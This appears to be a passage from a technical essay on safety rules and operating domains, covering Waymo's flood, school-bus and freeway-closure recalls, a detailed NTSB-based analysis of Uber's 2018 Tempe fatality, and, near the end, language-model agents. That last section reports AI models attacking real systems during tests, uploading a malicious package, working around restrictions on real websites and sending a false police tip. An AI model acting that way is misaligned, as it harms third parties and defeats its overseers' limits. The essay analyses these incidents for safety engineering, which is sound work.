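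AJC's *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods* (2026) describes another car in the same storm. Its passenger, the newspaper's videographer Rachael Knudsen, said that it got stuck three times and turned a 20-minute trip into one of two and a half hours. The first time, it pulled into a flooded church car park for safety, so here too the fallback caused the problem. Later it reportedly drove into a flooded road at normal speed, which suggests that it failed to recognise the water, a different fault from the one in San Antonio. The third time, it took the lane with more water under a bridge. A remote agent had to reverse it out of the car park and out from under the bridge.

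Waymo told AJC that weather service alerts are only one of its inputs. It did not answer a question about flooding not caused by weather, such as from a burst water main, which weather restrictions would not cover.

Cars also made the opposite mistake. In early May, a Waymo in Austin blocked a lane because of water on the road, while human drivers in the next lane got through without trouble, according to witnesses cited by FOX 7 Austin. In San Francisco on 18 November, Waymos stopped at flooded streets and blocked junctions.

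Wan and colleagues proved the same trade-off for dry roads and black ice. It applies here because a camera sees the surface of the water but not the road beneath it. Better ways to judge depth could reduce both kinds of mistake, while changing the rule or the ODD only reduces one kind by increasing the other. During the November storm, Waymo chose the most restrictive option and suspended its Bay Area service, telling customers that it would resume once the roads improved and the forecast looked clear.

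## A case the rules left out: the Tempe crash of 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, published the car's records together with the rules its software followed, so readers can work out which rule acted at each moment. The main sources are the NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and a technical paper from the same investigation, *Vehicle Automation Report*.

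### Inside the permitted conditions

Uber's ODD for Tempe allowed speeds up to 45 mph on mapped urban and rural roads, by day or night, in most weather except heavy rain and snow. On the night of the crash the road was dry and had street lighting, and the car was travelling at 45 mph. Uber's fleet had already driven this route about 50,000 times.

People on foot were not unusual there either. The NTSB had the city count pedestrians on this stretch, which has no pavement. The city counted 66 in 24 hours, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. Uber's operators, who supervised the cars from behind the wheel, said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. According to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*, their training covered such pedestrians. The software was not designed for them, so Herzberg was outside its design envelope even though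 she was inside the ODD.

### The rules

The software classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". The NTSB describes in detail the rules that used these labels, but not how Uber trained the classifier.

To predict an object's path, the software combined the object's earlier positions with a goal that depended on its label. It generally assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way. It also assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but might still predict that the person would cross if it kept recognising them as a pedestrian and measured their speed. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its earlier positions.

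Two limits applied to automatic braking. The car could slow down by at most 7 m/s², and its jerk, the rate at which braking changes, could be at most 5 m/s³. At that rate it takes 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted braking. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software treated the situation as an emergency and followed these steps:

1. It suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The operator could take over during this time, but the car sounded no alarm.
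2. If the danger remained after one second and the car could still avoid the collision within the two limits, it braked as hard as they allowed.
3. If the collision was no longer avoidable within the limits, the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently. It did not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

Together, these steps nearly ruled out hard braking in a real emergency. Suppose a car travelling at 19.3 m/s is 25 m from a stationary obstacle. It needs to brake at 7.5 m/s² to stop in time, which is over the limit, so it waits. One second later it is 5.7 m away and would have to brake at 33 m/s², far more than any car's brakes can deliver. The second step could therefore apply only if the danger had eased during the wait, for instance if a pedestrian had walked on.

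### The last 5.6 seconds

Herzberg was crossing from the car's left to its right, and the car was in the right-hand lane. This is how the software interpreted her, according to the NTSB:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Rule that acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Not in the car's way, so no response |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still | Unknown objects have no goal |
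| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still | New label, earlier positions discarded |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane | Vehicles follow their lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Left lane and standing still, alternating | Earlier positions discarded at each change |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still | Earlier positions discarded again |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Bicycles follow their lane |
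| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane | Unknown objects have no goal |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Emergency, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Collision unavoidable within the limits, alarm and gentle slowing |

At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, the direction she was walking. The plan made sense only for a stationary object. The car was already slowing slightly, from 44.7 to 43.2 mph, but only because its route included a right turn at the next junction.

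The rule against giving pedestrians a goal away from crosswalks never applied to her directly, because the software never labelled her a pedestrian. The rule about discarding positions mattered more. Based on the lane widths in the NTSB report, she walked about 9 m in the 5.6 seconds, or 1.6 m/s. If the software had kept her positions, it could have drawn a straight line through them 3.9 seconds before impact and predicted that she would be in the car's lane 2.7 seconds later. The car was then 74 m away and could have stopped by braking at 2.7 m/s², which would have caused passengers little discomfort.

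This assumes that the software could recognize the "vehicle" and the "other" object as the same thing. Commenters on 4brad's *Early leaks and reports on Uber weren't too long on the truth* disagree about how hard this is, and one argues that a bicycle seen from the side is especially difficult. Discarding the positions may have been a way to avoid joining the tracks of two different objects. It was still a poor choice for a classifier that changed labels so often, because the software never estimates a speed for an object that keeps being relabeled.

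### What the braking limits cost

The speed records make it possible to estimate how much difference each braking limit made. The car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 m/s) when the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, 40.5 mph (18.1 m/s) one second later, and 39 mph (17.4 m/s) when it hit her. Averaging the speeds over each interval gives its distance from her at the start:

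½ × (19.3 + 18.1) × 1.0 + ½ × (18.1 + 17.4) × 0.2 ≈ 22.3 m

If it had braked at 7 m/s² immediately, its speed on reaching her would have been

√(19.3² − 2 × 7 × 22.3) ≈ 7.8 m/s

With the jerk limit, braking builds up gradually. After t seconds the car's speed is 19.3 − 2.5t², and it has travelled 19.3t − (5/6)t³ metres. It covers the 22.3 m in about 1.24 seconds and is then still moving at 15.5 m/s. The same method gives the other rows of this table:

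| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 9.0 m/s² at once (the most the road allowed) | None, stops 1.6 m short |
| 7 m/s² at once | 7.8 m/s (28 km/h) |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 20 m/s³ | 10.4 m/s (37 km/h) |
| Up to 7 m/s², jerk limit of 5 m/s³ | 15.5 m/s (56 km/h) |
| None for one second, then 7 m/s² at once | 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) |
| What happened | 17.4 m/s (63 km/h) |

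These idealised figures leave out the time that software and brakes take to respond. A delay of 0.2 seconds would turn the stop in the first row into an impact at 6.4 m/s. The two rows with a jerk limit are also calculated as if the car was not yet braking at 1.2 seconds. Including its gentle slowing for the turn lowers the 15.5 m/s to about 13.6 m/s. The row with the one-second wait already includes this slowing because it starts from the 18.1 m/s recorded at the end of the wait. The 9.0 m/s² comes from police tests of the car's brakes and the road surface, which gave an average of 0.92 g.

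Even so, an impact at 7.8 m/s has one-fifth of the energy of one at 17.4 m/s, and a pedestrian is much more likely to survive it. The car would also have arrived about 0.4 seconds later, by which time Herzberg would have walked another 0.7 m, perhaps almost out of its path.

The jerk limit was nearly as harmful as the one-second wait, though it has received much less attention. It looks like a comfort setting, which the specification should have lifted in an emergency.

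### Why Uber suppressed emergency braking

Uber told the NTSB that it introduced the one-second wait because false alarms could cause needless extreme manoeuvres. The concern was reasonable. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that ISO 21448 treats needless emergency braking as a hazard because it can cause rear-end crashes. In the 18 months before Tempe, Uber's test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of these, another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say how many of the 25 followed needless braking.

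According to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018), some former employees suggested a less respectable motive. They thought the project's leaders wanted to give Uber's new chief executive a smooth demonstration ride at a time when the cars still braked for the shadows of tree branches. This account is second-hand, and the official reports do not mention it.

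A recent simulation shows the same trade-off without such pressure. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, added a rule-based emergency brake to a learned driving model and ran it through 150 scenes. On average, the number of scenes with collisions that were the car's fault fell from 34 to 11, but the number in which another vehicle hit it from behind rose from 15 to 24. To reduce false alarms, the team limited the brake to obstacles within 1.3 m of the car's planned path. In one set of runs, six of the 12 remaining at-fault collisions involved obstacles about 2 m to the side that entered this strip too late or not at all. Uber's software similarly took no account of Herzberg while she was in the next lane.

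A system can filter out false alarms without waiting a full second, in which a car at 19 m/s travels 19 m. Like the guard that needs five alarms in a row, it can require confirmation over a fraction of a second. Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, describe a separate braking system that normally waits for several consecutive laser scans to agree. It skips the wait if an object is already close and blocks enough of the car's path. It can also brake based on position alone, before it has a reliable speed for the object, and the lack of a reliable speed was the difficulty at Tempe.

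### The guard that Uber switched off

The test car was a Volvo XC90 with a factory-fitted emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians and cyclists. The system was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo gave the NTSB two reasons: the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands if both sent them. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber details why its driverless SUV killed a pedestrian* (2018) had earlier reported that the reason was to avoid erratic braking.

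Volvo later simulated what its system would have done, using 20 versions of Herzberg's walking speed and direction. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.4 seconds before. In 17 versions, the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and the system's stated upper speed for pedestrians was 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed when braking would have begun. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the situation on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. Uber had therefore replaced a working safety system with one that was worse in some respects, as the NTSB also concluded.

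### The operator and the official findings

Both systems were prevented from braking hard, so safety depended on the operator. The company required operators to watch the road and keep their hands near the wheel and a foot near the brake. This operator was streaming a television programme on a phone and spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards it. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

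The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped the car in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight section of road, 74 m from the crash. This estimate seems too low, because it appears to come from subtracting the car's stopping time of 2.1 seconds from the 3.9 seconds that remained before impact. A car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in that time at constant speed. Full braking from 20 m/s takes about 22 m, so the driver could have waited about 2.6 seconds. This further strengthens the case that an attentive driver would have prevented the crash.

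The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It also listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators, and no adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It attributed all three to the company's poor safety culture. Further factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

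Uber had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. In autumn 2017 it had also cut the number of people in each car from two to one. The operator in the crash had driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Research that the NTSB cites shows that people get worse at noticing a machine's failures when those failures are rare.

According to *What's my role?* (Ryan et al., 2024), prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, and the company settled with Herzberg's family out of court.

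### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. By then it had changed nearly every rule that had affected how the car responded to Herzberg. The software could now predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, and it kept an object's earlier positions when it changed the object's label. Uber had removed the one-second wait, raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³ and allowed hard braking even when it could only make the impact less severe. It also moved its radars to another frequency, so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, and put a second person back in the car.

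Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software and told the NTSB that this version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It also reported that the software predicted she would cross and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The result is plausible, since even gentle braking from 88 m is enough to avoid a collision. But Uber's engineers knew about this case when they changed the software, so the result is little evidence of how it would handle other situations that the rules leave out.

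Uber also said that false alarms had not increased since it removed the wait. This is weak evidence about false alarms at 45 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² needs 9 m to stop from 25 mph but 29 m from 45 mph, so fewer distant, uncertain detections require emergency braking at the lower speed.

Safe Autonomy's review *Uber ATG safety report* (2018) praised Uber's new openness. But it found that the company explained how it used perception without saying how it would validate it, apart from road tests and some simulation. Other developers also said little about validating perception, according to the review.

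### How far the rules explain the death

One commenter on 4brad argues that the car hit Herzberg because it failed to track her path, and that the braking rules only made the impact worse. The calculations mostly support this. Even under both braking limits, the car could have stopped in about 42 m, so it could have avoided her if it had predicted her path correctly 2.2 seconds before impact. However, full braking 1.2 seconds before impact might just have stopped the car in time, so without the braking rules she might have survived even with the late prediction.

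The classifier was partly to blame, because the software would probably have predicted her crossing if it had consistently labelled her a pedestrian. But its errors need not have been fatal, because the sensors had located her early and roughly where she was, and the car only needed to detect that something was moving into its lane. The rules made that detection depend on a stable label, which the NTSB considers too much to expect of a system still in development.

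The rules matter just as much despite the operator's inattention. Uber designed them on the assumption that a person would handle emergencies, but gave that person one second and no alarm. Correcting either the inattention or the rules would probably have made up for the other. Investigators named only the operator in the official probable cause, but in their findings they also criticised the braking design, the removal of Volvo's system and Uber's failure to manage the software's known limitations.

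Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB vice chairman, noted in a statement attached to the report that nearly 75% of US pedestrian deaths occur in the dark and more than 70% between intersections, away from crosswalks. Even before the crash, a hazard analysis that started from accident statistics would have put a person crossing between intersections at night near the top of its list.

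## Rules that fire wrongly: school buses, closed freeways and software agents

Uber's designers left a common situation out of their rules. Even when engineers foresee a situation and write a rule for it, the system can behave dangerously because the rule applies at the wrong moment, gives way to a less important goal or depends on a false assumption about the surroundings. Waymo's recalls of 2025 and 2026 involved the first two problems. The third arose in Anthropic's tests of software agents, which are language models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves.

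### A courtesy feature and a stopped school bus

In Texas, a driver who approaches a school bus showing its stop signals must stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, some Waymo robotaxis slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove on too early. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* describes one such case in Austin, when a student was crossing the street.

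The cause was a feature that Waymo had designed to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking that bus, or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path. The feature had not caused this until a software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the car predicts what other road users intend to do. Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September.

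On 22 September, a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and went past before the bus had retracted its stop arm. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in such events and wrote a fix, which they installed across the fleet between 5 and 17 November. The company decided in December to recall the 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

The cars were in effect following two requirements:

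while a school bus shows its stop signals, stay stopped

if the car is blocking a priority vehicle, move out of the way

Each rule is sensible by itself, but the specification also has to state which one takes priority when both apply. The conflict could have arisen under the older software too, for example if an ambulance came up behind a car waiting for a school bus, but the new predictions made it frequent enough to notice.

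Even a better predictor can have this effect. In a hypothetical case, the car moves out of the way when it estimates a more than 50% chance that it is blocking a bus. The old predictor predicts that a stopped bus will stay stopped and estimates 20%. The new one has learned that buses usually pull out within a minute and estimates 70%. The new estimate may be more accurate, but the car now drives past the children. Nobody has changed the 50% threshold, and the feature would still pass every test that used the old predictor's outputs.

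Waymo did not state in the filing which of these parts were learned, and it left the section on the cause blank. The predictor probably was learned, since the company describes a large learned model that predicts what other road users will do. The courtesy feature could be a few lines of code, a penalty in the planner or a behavior the model learned in training. This affects the repair, because engineers can rank one written rule below another and verify the order, but to fix a learned behavior they have to retrain and test the model or add a guard that blocks the movement.

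The fix gave staying stopped for a school bus priority over clearing the way. This is better than adjusting the predictor, because it should still work after the predictor next changes. It depends on the car recognising the bus's signals, but in these incidents the car had already begun to yield.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes what a system's makers want it to do from what keeps it from harming anyone. For example, a car's makers want it to get into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 m/s². The courtesy feature had an intended purpose but also needed a safety limit of this kind.

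### Incidents after the repair

Waymo linked 12 citations to the courtesy feature, but schools reported more incidents than that, and some of the others may have had different causes. The Austin school district listed 19 incidents in a letter that asked Waymo to stop driving when children travel to and from school. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, wrote to Waymo about the letter. The Straits Times adds that schools in Atlanta recorded six violations. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that five of the Austin incidents came in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Waymo believed its updated cars handled school buses better than human drivers do.

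One later incident had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car's software then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop, four of them before the Waymo did. Nobody was hurt.

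Here the car yielded correctly and sent the assistant a sensible question, but then acted on a wrong answer. Engineers could require the car and the assistant to agree before the car moves. This helps less if the assistant relies on the car's own camera images, because glare or a passing lorry can mislead both. Under this rule, a car would also stay stopped in the road whenever it mistook another vehicle for a school bus with its lights on.

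In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the recall had worked. Most of the known incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the remedy. Their timing does not show that the courtesy feature is still at fault, and Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* lists finding the causes among the inquiry's aims. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March. That is encouraging, although the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

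### Cars in closed freeway lanes

On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past freeway ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars learn of closures and respond to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars in the May incidents may have put too much weight on avoiding other freeway dangers, failed to recognise the work zone, or both.

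Waymo did not name the other hazards or explain how its cars weigh them. A common method is to give every possible path a penalty and choose the path with the lowest, and some invented numbers show why the two causes can be hard to separate. Suppose staying in the lane has a penalty of 8 because of a slow lorry ahead. Driving between the cones has a penalty of

p · c

where p is the probability, in the car's estimate, that the lane is closed, and c is the penalty for entering a closed lane. If c is 5, the car enters even when it is certain of the closure, because 5 is less than 8. This is a wrong priority. If engineers raise c to 20, a car that is certain stays out. But a car that puts the chance at 20% still enters, since its penalty is only 4, and this is mostly a failure of recognition.

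Engineers could keep the uncertain car out of the closed lane by raising the penalty c above 40. But a car that was certain of the closure would then not move over until it faced a hazard five times as serious as the lorry, and it might not use an empty closed lane even to escape a crash. Improving recognition is usually better than compensating for its errors with an extreme penalty.

The June remedy, part of a recall of 3,871 vehicles, addressed both. Waymo made its software better at recognizing construction zones and more likely to rank them above other freeway hazards. It also made the cars slow down whenever they detect that they may be in one, which reduces the danger to workers even if the car has already made the first mistake. Waymo gave remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered a construction zone. It began installing the software on 16 June and started returning to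 freeways on 25 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return a month later.

Cars were entering closed lanes again by October. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) counts 11 entries from 1 October to 9 November. The sequence for the year was as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars pass ramp closure signs in Phoenix | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has made changes |
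| 18 May | Seven cars drive between cones in the Bay Area | Waymo restricts freeway driving again and decides on a recall in June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight cars enter closed lanes | On 6 November, Waymo reduces the cars' exposure to closures |
| 9 November | Three cars enter lanes closed with cones | California bans Waymo from freeways on 11 November |

*Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) reports that three cars drove into an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November, one of the incidents that California cited. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding traffic back, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

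California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's robotaxis "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from freeways, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It will lift the ban once Waymo shows that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. After the ban, Waymo also stopped driverless freeway trips in every other state, but continued testing there with specialists behind the wheel.

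On 19 November, Waymo filed a recall over cars entering closed freeway lanes, covering about 4,500 vehicles by Infobae's count. Waymo was still working on the remedy when the recall was announced the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. None of the closed-lane entries behind this recall caused a collision or an injury, and the fleet's crash rate per mile is falling, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*.

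### Repairing one case at a time

The counts alone are not enough to tell whether the June remedy helped. Thirteen cars entered work zones in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and eleven entered closed lanes in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. But Waymo had restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, and between the two periods it expanded its fleet and, in September, added freeway service in Austin. The rate per mile may well have fallen, but even then it was still too high for the regulator.

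The entries also came in groups, with five on 19 April, seven on 18 May and three on 9 November. Cars with the same software are likely to repeat a mistake, such as misreading a line of cones, that the next human driver may not make. The cars therefore probably misjudged far fewer different closures than the number of cars involved. For the same reason, a test in which 50 cars pass one closure correctly is hardly better than a test with one car. To show that entries are rare, Waymo would need to test its cars at thousands of different closures, just as a tester of a pedestrian detector needs thousands of different people. While it looks for the cause, a company can limit repeats by keeping the rest of the fleet off a road as soon as one car makes a mistake there.

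In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan is relaxed about repeated repairs. The patrol vehicles on Interstate 280 were running a traffic break, in which police weave slowly across all the lanes with their lights on to hold traffic back, for instance while someone removes debris. Hogan recalls being confused by one at first but slowing down anyway. Hogan thinks driving is full of such improvised arrangements, and that developers will have to deal with them "recall by recall" as they come up.

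How well this works depends on how the failures are distributed. If ten kinds of situation cause 90% of them, ten good repairs remove most of the danger, but if there are 1,000 equally common kinds, ten repairs remove only 1%. Hogan's argument fits traffic breaks, which are rare and odd, but it fits closed lanes badly, because roadworks are very common on freeways and Waymo had already tried twice to repair its handling of them.

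Some of the repairs seem to have been narrower than the problem. The June software improved the response to emergency vehicles, but by Waymo's description only when the car detects that it may be in a construction zone, and police can start a traffic break anywhere. Engineers responding to a single incident have to decide how general a rule to draw from it. "Respond better to police in construction zones" is easier to test than "do not pass police who are holding traffic back", but it covers fewer cases.

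Another of Waymo's November recalls concerns people directing traffic by hand at junctions. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo finished the update on 6 November. If the car dropped the officer's instruction when it lost sight of the officer, the fault resembles the one at Tempe, where Uber's software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions each time her label changed. An engineer could then treat both as one problem, in which software discards information that is still true because the latest image no longer shows it, and search for other places where this happens.

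Narrowing the operational design domain (ODD) is quicker than either kind of repair, but it works only if the car can detect when it is leaving it. Infobae describes what Waymo did on 6 November as a change to its operating conditions, whereas Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, calls it a software update. The change was supposed to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three cars drove into closed lanes three days later. As with the restrictions after the flood recall, a company can keep its cars away only from closures it knows about. Road crews can move cones at any time, and Infobae points out that maps made in advance then no longer match the road.

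California's ban is much cruder, but it doesn't have this weakness, because a car can check on a stored map whether a road is a freeway, and that does not change overnight. However, the ban also prevents every freeway trip, including the great majority that would not have met a closure.

### Agents told that they were in a simulation

A limit can fail without any conflict between rules if the system has wrong information about its surroundings. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Engineers run such tests to learn how dangerous the models would be if misused, and normally use simulated targets. In these tests they told the models that everything was simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded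 a malicious package to a public software repository.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models' behaviour was misaligned, meaning that it departed from what their makers intend. The models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. The company was assessing its own models, but its assessment was unflattering. Meta also confirmed a similar incident, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026), as did Google, according to The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026).

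The tests were guaranteed to be harmless only if every target was an imitation. Under that assumption, nobody needed to limit the attacks themselves. If a target was real, only the model's own judgment could stop the attack.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how reliable that judgment would have to be. Suppose engineers tell a model that its target is simulated, and such statements are true 99% of the time. The model then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely on a real system as on a simulated one. The odds in favour of a simulation fall from 99:1 to 99:20, a probability of about 83%. A model that acts on the more likely possibility will carry on, with a 17% chance of attacking somebody's real computers. If such an attack is 1,000 times as bad as abandoning a test for no reason, the model should stop whenever the chance that the target is real exceeds about 0.1%. The engineers'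 statement alone leaves a 1% chance, so it would not justify starting the test, let alone continuing after the warning sign.

The better protection is a barrier that does not depend on the model's judgment. Like a speed cap, a test network with no outside connection works whatever the model requests. In Anthropic's tests, people had set up the connection wrongly, so the hand-made barrier failed first and the model then failed to make up for it. Engineers can reduce this risk by testing the barrier from the model's side before each run, instead of relying on the settings that are supposed to create it.

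*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes actions that Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* and The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites...* (both October 2026) report that in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

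The agent in this case had run into the limit and worked around it, which is a different failure from misjudging the surroundings. One of Wan and colleagues' conditions for a reliable guard, that every command must pass through it, explains why the limit could still fail. A car's motor has one input, so a cap on that input is hard to avoid, but a software agent can often reach the same result in several ways, and restricting one leaves the others open. To restrain an agent that is strongly inclined to finish its task, engineers have to limit the result, such as any contact with outside systems, rather than one way of achieving it.

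Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is the same kind of measure as California's freeway ban, and it has a similar drawback, because evaluators learn less about how an agent behaves online when they test it without the live internet.

### Operating conditions for language-model agents

Khlaaf proposed in 2023 that general AI systems should have an ODD too. The argument starts from aviation, where authorities certify a particular design against particular requirements, rather than "aircraft" for every purpose. A language model has so many possible uses that nobody can assess the risk of all of them together. A developer should therefore define each intended use and assess its risk separately. Khlaaf groups the conditions under five headings: the field of application, the people involved, the routes by which harm could arise, the legally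 protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at risk, such as data and money.

This makes the assessment manageable, but the list is mainly for analysts. A running agent cannot easily check most of the entries. Khlaaf also does not settle how to estimate each hazard's likelihood, and considers this an unsolved problem for learned systems.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose something that works while the agent is running. Their example is a care robot directed by a language model. A caregiver asks it to visit three rooms before 15:00, bring water where needed and not disturb anyone who is resting. Three separate checks then apply:

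1. Before the robot looks at its surroundings, the first check compares the plan with the request and with the home's policies. It rejects a plan that forgets the water or enters a room during rest hours.
2. The second check compares the current situation with the ODD. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the robot skips it. A corridor is badly lit but still within the ODD, provided that the robot keeps below a certain speed.
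3. The third check monitors the robot's movements and can override them, like the guards on cars and aircraft.

The ODD in the second check includes physical layout, what the sensors can perceive, and circumstances such as the time of day, much as it would for a car. For agents that work inside institutions, Bensalem and colleagues also include who has authorised what and social limits such as privacy. The same check sets the agent's level of autonomy, the tools it may use and how long it may act before it has to stop for a review. If the situation moves outside the ODD, the system restricts the plan or hands over to a person.

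The guarantees are probabilities. If the three checks fail with probabilities f₁, f₂ and f₃, then whatever the connection between their failures,

P(all three hold) ≥ 1 − (f₁ + f₂ + f₃)

If each check fails 1% of the time, at least 97% of tasks are safe by this measure, so up to 30 in every 1,000 could be unsafe. If each check fails 40% of the time, the bound falls below zero and gives no information. Bensalem and colleagues cite AgentSpec, a language for writing rules that software enforces on agents, which prevented unsafe actions in more than 90% of cases with coding agents. That is useful, but a failure rate near 10% is far too high for this kind of bound to be reassuring. Bensalem and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to estimate the rates properly, because an agent's successive actions are not independent and its surroundings change over time.

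Their strongest claim is that no system with fewer than three checks can be sufficient, because each check needs information available only at its own stage. The point about timing is sound, since a check made before the agent looks at the world cannot establish that a room is closed. But they count a single component that checks at all three moments as three stages, so the claim is partly true by definition. An agent that only handles files and websites also needs the third check much less than a robot that could knock someone over.

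The second check is the one relevant to Anthropic's incidents, which the paper does not discuss. An ODD for those tests could have required only that the agent be unable to reach anything except the listed test machines. If a monitor had tried to contact an outside address before the test and received an answer, it would have found the ODD violated and stopped the run. Reading the test's description would not have revealed the violation, because the description was false. Bensalem and colleagues base their verdict on an estimate of the state of the world, which has to come from measurement.

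Some conditions, such as whether a message would invade somebody's privacy, are much harder for a program to check than which machine an agent is contacting. Engineers who give the privacy judgment to a second language model add another learned component to the guard.

In one respect, though, software agents are easier to limit than cars. A car that stops for every situation missing from its list will eventually stop in a motorway lane. An agent that pauses before contacting an unlisted website usually delays its user by a few minutes, unless it was halfway through a change that cannot wait. Its developers can often accept this delay and forbid whatever they have not listed.

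## Learned and hand-written behaviour compared in new situations

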